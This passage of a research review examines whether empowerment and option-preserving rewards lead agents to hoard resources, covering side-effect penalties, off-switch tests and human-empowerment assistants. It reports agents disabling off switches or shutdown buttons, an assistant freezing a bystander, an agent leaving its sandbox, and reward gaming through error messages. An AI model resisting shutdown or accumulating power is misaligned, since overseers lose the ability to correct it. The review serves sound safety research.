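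The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* looked about 20 steps ahead on average, so they could have used several pieces of wood. Ji and colleagues write that the agent quickly accumulated many resources, but they don't report how many units of each material it carried, so we can't tell whether it stopped when it had enough.

To test whether an empowerment-maximizing agent collects for variety or quantity, researchers could place it in worlds with plenty of wood and record how many different items it holds, and how many units of each, after the first 100 steps. They could then compare these counts with the amounts the agent could use within its horizon, and with the stock of an agent rewarded with one point per unit. The empowerment-maximizing agent would be hoarding if it kept collecting wood long after it had enough for every table and tool, and collecting for variety if it had a little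 of everything.

A more direct test would be to change the inventory and measure the effect on the empowerment estimate. The training method for Crafter already copies game states to try several skills from the same point. Researchers could copy a state, add one piece of wood and calculate the empowerment again. The first few pieces should raise the estimate noticeably. If the twentieth piece raised it by about as much as the first, the reward would work much like a resource reward, regardless of how it is defined.

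### People playing the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play a slightly easier version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without a score or any instructions about what to aim for. They then calculated how much empowerment each player had experienced. The adults and children who experienced more empowerment also unlocked more achievements. The variety of states players visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while their empowerment kept rising steadily.

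The way Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment makes it hard to tell whether this correlation means that people seek empowerment and gather resources as a result. They used a horizon of one step and described each state by the contents of the inventory, the kind of cell the player was facing, and any increase in health, food, water or energy. They calculated the empowerment of each state from what had happened when the player tried different actions there, then added up the results over all the states.

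Because of this sum, the total increases with the player's stock even when the player's options don't. Suppose a player facing a tree can either collect a piece of wood or not, which gives 1 bit of empowerment however much wood the player already has. A player who has faced this choice with every amount of wood from zero to four pieces has been in five different states and has a total of 5 bits. A player who has faced it with every amount from zero to eight has a total of 9 bits, though neither player ever had more than 1 bit at a time. New materials and tools also create new states, so players who unlock more achievements will tend to have higher totals whatever their motives.

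Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents, but none of them to maximize empowerment. One kind was rewarded for novelty, another for visiting varied states, and a third for achievements and health. The agents rewarded for achievements reached about as much empowerment as those rewarded for novelty, and more than those rewarded for visiting varied states. Agents can therefore reach high empowerment while pursuing something else, so high empowerment in human players doesn't show that they were seeking it.

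### Agents that eat to keep moving

Agents with a different option-keeping reward provide clearer evidence about resources as a means. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent earns reward for behaving in varied ways. At each step, the reward is

α × entropy of the agent's action + β × entropy of the next state

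where α and β are weights that the designer chooses, and a discount factor reduces later rewards. Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whereas this reward depends on what it does. It also differs from empowerment in its treatment of chance. If β is above zero, the agent can earn reward from random events that it doesn't control.

In the first experiment, β was zero, so only varied actions earned reward. The agent moved through a gridworld of four rooms, each with a food source. It could choose among up to nine moves, including staying still, so it could earn at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, per step. Each step used one unit of energy, and in one set of tests each visit to a food source added ten units, up to a maximum of 100. Energy itself earned no reward, but without it the agent couldn't move, which left it with only one possible action and no further reward.

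The agent stored enough energy to travel through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its moves and went straight to the food. A second agent, which earned reward for food, survived equally long and also accumulated energy, but it spent most of its time beside one food source rather than using the energy to travel.

Ji and colleagues reported the contrast with an agent rewarded only for surviving without giving figures, but a second experiment supports it. A mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it around an obstacle. With the occupancy reward, the mouse lured the cat away from the food by circling the obstacle, clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse that earned one point for each step it survived stayed closer to the food and made up to 90 per cent of its circles in the same direction. The occupancy reward also worked in a larger simulation with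 a four-legged robot, where the researchers had to approximate the best policy. When the robot started far from the food, it walked directly there, then wandered off in various directions.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that agents of this kind preserve their lives because they can't produce more variety after death. The empowerment-maximizing agents in the same four rooms also went to the food when their energy was low, so both option-keeping rewards led agents to seek a resource they needed to keep acting. Neither experiment tests for hoarding, because the food never ran out and the agent could store only a limited amount of energy.

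### Access instead of stock

An AI system that works on a computer may gain more options from a password than from any stockpile. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured effective empowerment for language models that browse websites and use software tools. Their method trains two scores for how well a later page fits what came before, one using the current page and the agent's action and the other using only the page. The average difference between the scores estimates how much the action influenced what the agent saw later. In a gridworld and a puzzle, where they could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked closely with those values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

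In one experiment, the agent had to manage an online shop but wasn't logged in. The username and password were on a hidden page of the website. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, and it failed without that memory. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clearer for the password than for the username, probably because the agent typed the password second and a valid username alone doesn't give access.

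A password isn't a resource in the sense used here, because logging in doesn't use it up and a second copy adds nothing. An agent with an empowerment reward would have a reason to get every password that opens something new, but not to collect duplicates. It could gain a great deal of control this way while its money and computing power stayed the same, and a measure of resource accumulation wouldn't include that gain.

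The agents had to log in to do their tasks in the shop, so the experiment doesn't show that language models seek passwords just to have options. Song and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power.

Their other results suggest that an agent trained on such an estimate might not seek anything useful. In tasks on a copy of the website Reddit, one model left the test environment in about 40 per cent of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. Its estimated empowerment was fairly high because it reached many different pages, but it did poorly on its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models failed nearly every task, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones. The smaller models made up many invalid commands, and each produced a different error message. As with the worthless light switches, an agent could earn a high reward by producing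 varied error messages, without gaining resources or access.

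## Can an agent keep options open without gathering more?

The earlier example of Gallow's agent with random desires suggested that preserving options and gathering resources do not always go together. A designer who wants an agent to preserve its existing options without seeking new ones can keep the ordinary task reward and subtract a penalty when the agent's actions change what it could do later. Researchers devised these penalties to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains.

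### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

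penalty = average over all states y of max(0, R(b; y) − R(s; y))

Gains count as zero, so they neither add to the penalty nor make up for losses elsewhere.

Suppose an agent stands beside a mine with one lump of ore. The ore can be in the ground, in the agent's cart or with a buyer. With γ set to 1, only permanent losses matter. If the agent can't put the ore back or buy it back, it can reach all three states before mining, two after mining and one after selling. Compared with leaving the ore alone, mining it carries a penalty of 1/3, and mining and selling it carries a penalty of 2/3.

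Now suppose the agent can tip the ore back down the shaft, and the buyer will return it for the same price. All three states stay within reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always zero. It would also be zero for a thousand lumps, so an agent rewarded for each lump in the cart would empty the mine. With a discount factor of 0.9, mining one lump instead carries a penalty of 0.033, because putting it back takes a step. Relative reachability therefore allows unlimited accumulation as long as the agent could undo it, but it would penalize selling the bridge between the two islands, because that would put half the cells out of reach.

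Penalizing lost empowerment would not have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay constant when an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, so an agent could avoid the penalty for destroying something by replacing it with something else.

### Penalizing gains as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Under attainable utility preservation, the reward for taking action a in state s is

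R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could get from then on if auxiliary goal i were its real goal.

Because of the absolute value bars, the agent is penalized as much for gains as for losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because they want people to be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides or disables its off switch can achieve far more than one that has been shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

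Suppose the mine will close permanently at the end of this step, but the agent could still tip ore down the shaft afterwards. Each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the agent can get the ore into one particular state, and 0 otherwise. If the agent waits, the ore stays in the ground and the goals are worth 1, 0 and 0. If it mines, they are all worth 1. Relative reachability gives no penalty, because mining puts nothing out of reach. Attainable utility preservation adds up the changes in the goals' values, which total 2, and divides by their total value after waiting, which is 1. The result is 2. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for mining is 1.34 points, so the agent leaves the ore unless the task reward for mining is greater than that.

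The penalty nearly disappears if the mine stays open. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goals are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 after waiting and 0.9, 1 and 0.9 after mining. The changes add up to 0.29 out of a total of 2.71, so mining loses the agent only 0.07 points. As with the coin on the floor, an agent with ore in reach already has most of the options that holding it would provide. Attainable utility preservation therefore discourages an agent from taking what it would otherwise lose, but does little to stop it collecting from a supply that will still be there later.

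### How the baseline can undo the penalty

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Suppose a rival is about to take the ore. Once the ore is gone, the agent can no longer reach some states that it could reach at the start, so it is penalized for something the rival did. It can avoid this by mining the ore first or blocking the rival, so a penalty meant to preserve options gives it a reason to gather.

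Comparing the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, because the ore would be gone in either case. But the comparison can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In the closing mine, an agent rewarded once for mining could mine the ore, collect the reward, and then tip the ore back down the shaft, which returns the mine to its baseline state and ends the penalty.

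Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which is called the stepwise baseline. The agent is then penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But comparing a single step misses delayed effects. If the mine closes in five steps, waiting one step looks almost harmless, because the agent could still mine on the next step. Turner and colleagues handle this by simulating several further steps of inaction after each choice.

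That doesn't solve every case. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open its front door to go to a shop. Unless it then closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the method gives the agent no reason to close the door. They recommend comparing with inaction from the start of the episode, although they favoured the stepwise baseline in their 2018 paper.

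The choice of auxiliary goals matters just as much. If they all concern vases, the agent can empty the closing mine without penalty. If the only goal is to have the ore in the ground, mining again incurs no penalty, because the agent can put the ore back. Relative reachability has the same weakness if its states record only the agent's position. Similarly, the choice of observed variables in Crafter determined which options counted.

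### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested variants of both penalties in five gridworlds. They checked whether the agent wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stopped a pallet moving towards a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
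| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, but only losses count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, but compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same, but compared with never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The full method passed every test with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, and in a separate test of a simpler version, five goals were enough. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better. The test worlds also contained nothing to accumulate.

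The test closest to resource gathering involves a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, moving toward a person who will eat it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, some of which involved the sushi. The agent took the dish off the belt in every episode. When they added a baseline, which removed the reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agent left the dish alone. In a deterministic world, this corrected reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

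These worlds had few states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and measured side effects by the damage to green cells unrelated to the task. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. On another task, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third, the agent earned less reward. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

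*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes, so it does not penalize gains. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. The penalty is based on how far several evaluators' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default. Neither paper's experiments measure whether agents gather resources.

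### Rewarding someone else's options

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. An agent could instead be rewarded for the options of the person it assists. Its own resources would then count only through their effect on that person's options.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but then stops matching what the programmer wants. The researchers aimed to train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

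The method needs only finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how likely the text after the cut was. It then selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to produce that much. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, given the words before them. The first three words have a total probability of 0.85, and all four have a total probability of 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

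The method relates to empowerment because what someone types next can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If a word is nearly certain, the programmer has almost no influence through typing it and loses little if the assistant types it instead. But a word can also be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program. The method also never calculates how many options the programmer has once the assistant stops, so it approximates empowerment rather loosely.

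Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another language model. In simulations where a model played the programmer, one assistant more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. Eighteen people then programmed with the researchers' assistant and with an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person instead of 333), and they were about half as long. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance.

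This assistant could not gather resources, because it could only add a piece of text and wait. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent, but say their own methods don't pose this risk because they focus on collaboration with people. That argument is reasonable for a tool that completes code, but less so for an assistant that can spend money or run other programs on a person's behalf.

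### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues found that helping a user can disempower a bystander. In their 5 × 5 gridworlds, both people walk to goals that keep moving, while an assistant shifts boxes that can block their way. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

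| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses, if the assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | The same, if it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The highest figure therefore comes from the assistant that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to freeze the bystander. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

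These numbers compare the assistant with one that acts at random, so an assistant can count as disempowering the bystander just by leaving them trapped. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box and free the bystander by accident. In other layouts the assistant causes the harm itself. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

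Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Only room to move was scarce in these worlds, but an assistant that gathered money or ore for one person could similarly leave less for others.

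### Would the assistant still gather resources?

An assistant rewarded only for increasing a person's options still has a reason to gather whatever would increase them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) rewarded a robot for the number of goals a person could reliably attain, without telling it which goal the person had. A locked door stood in the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the doorway. The key was useful to the robot only for opening the door. Because there was only one door to unlock, the experiment couldn't show how much the robot would have gathered if more had been useful.

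The mine shows how the amount could grow. Suppose an assistant digs up one lump of ore per step, or three per step once it has bought a pickaxe for three lumps. It has ten steps to increase a person's options, and the person can give away any number of lumps at the donation box. Digging by hand produces ten lumps, worth 3.46 bits to the person. If the assistant spends its first three lumps on the pickaxe, it produces 21 in the remaining seven steps, worth 4.46 bits. It therefore invests before it hands anything over, and with more time it might also buy a second pickaxe or a larger mine.

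The same reasoning applies to the assistant's own survival. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove for a simple model that a robot rewarded for human power will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. It will usually leave a pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often or its help makes too large a difference. They also predict, without a formal proof, that the robot will tend to divide resources equally between people. But they warn that it might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

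The reward also doesn't always give the assistant a reason to hand over what it gathers. If the assistant reliably gave the person any ore they asked for, the person would have almost the same options whether the ore was in its store or theirs. The assistant could then keep the whole stock, and the person would depend on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing such dependence by making the assistant plan as if it might, with a small probability, start to act at random or even against human power. Ore in the assistant's store would then be less useful to the person than ore they held themselves, so the assistant would have a reason to hand it over.
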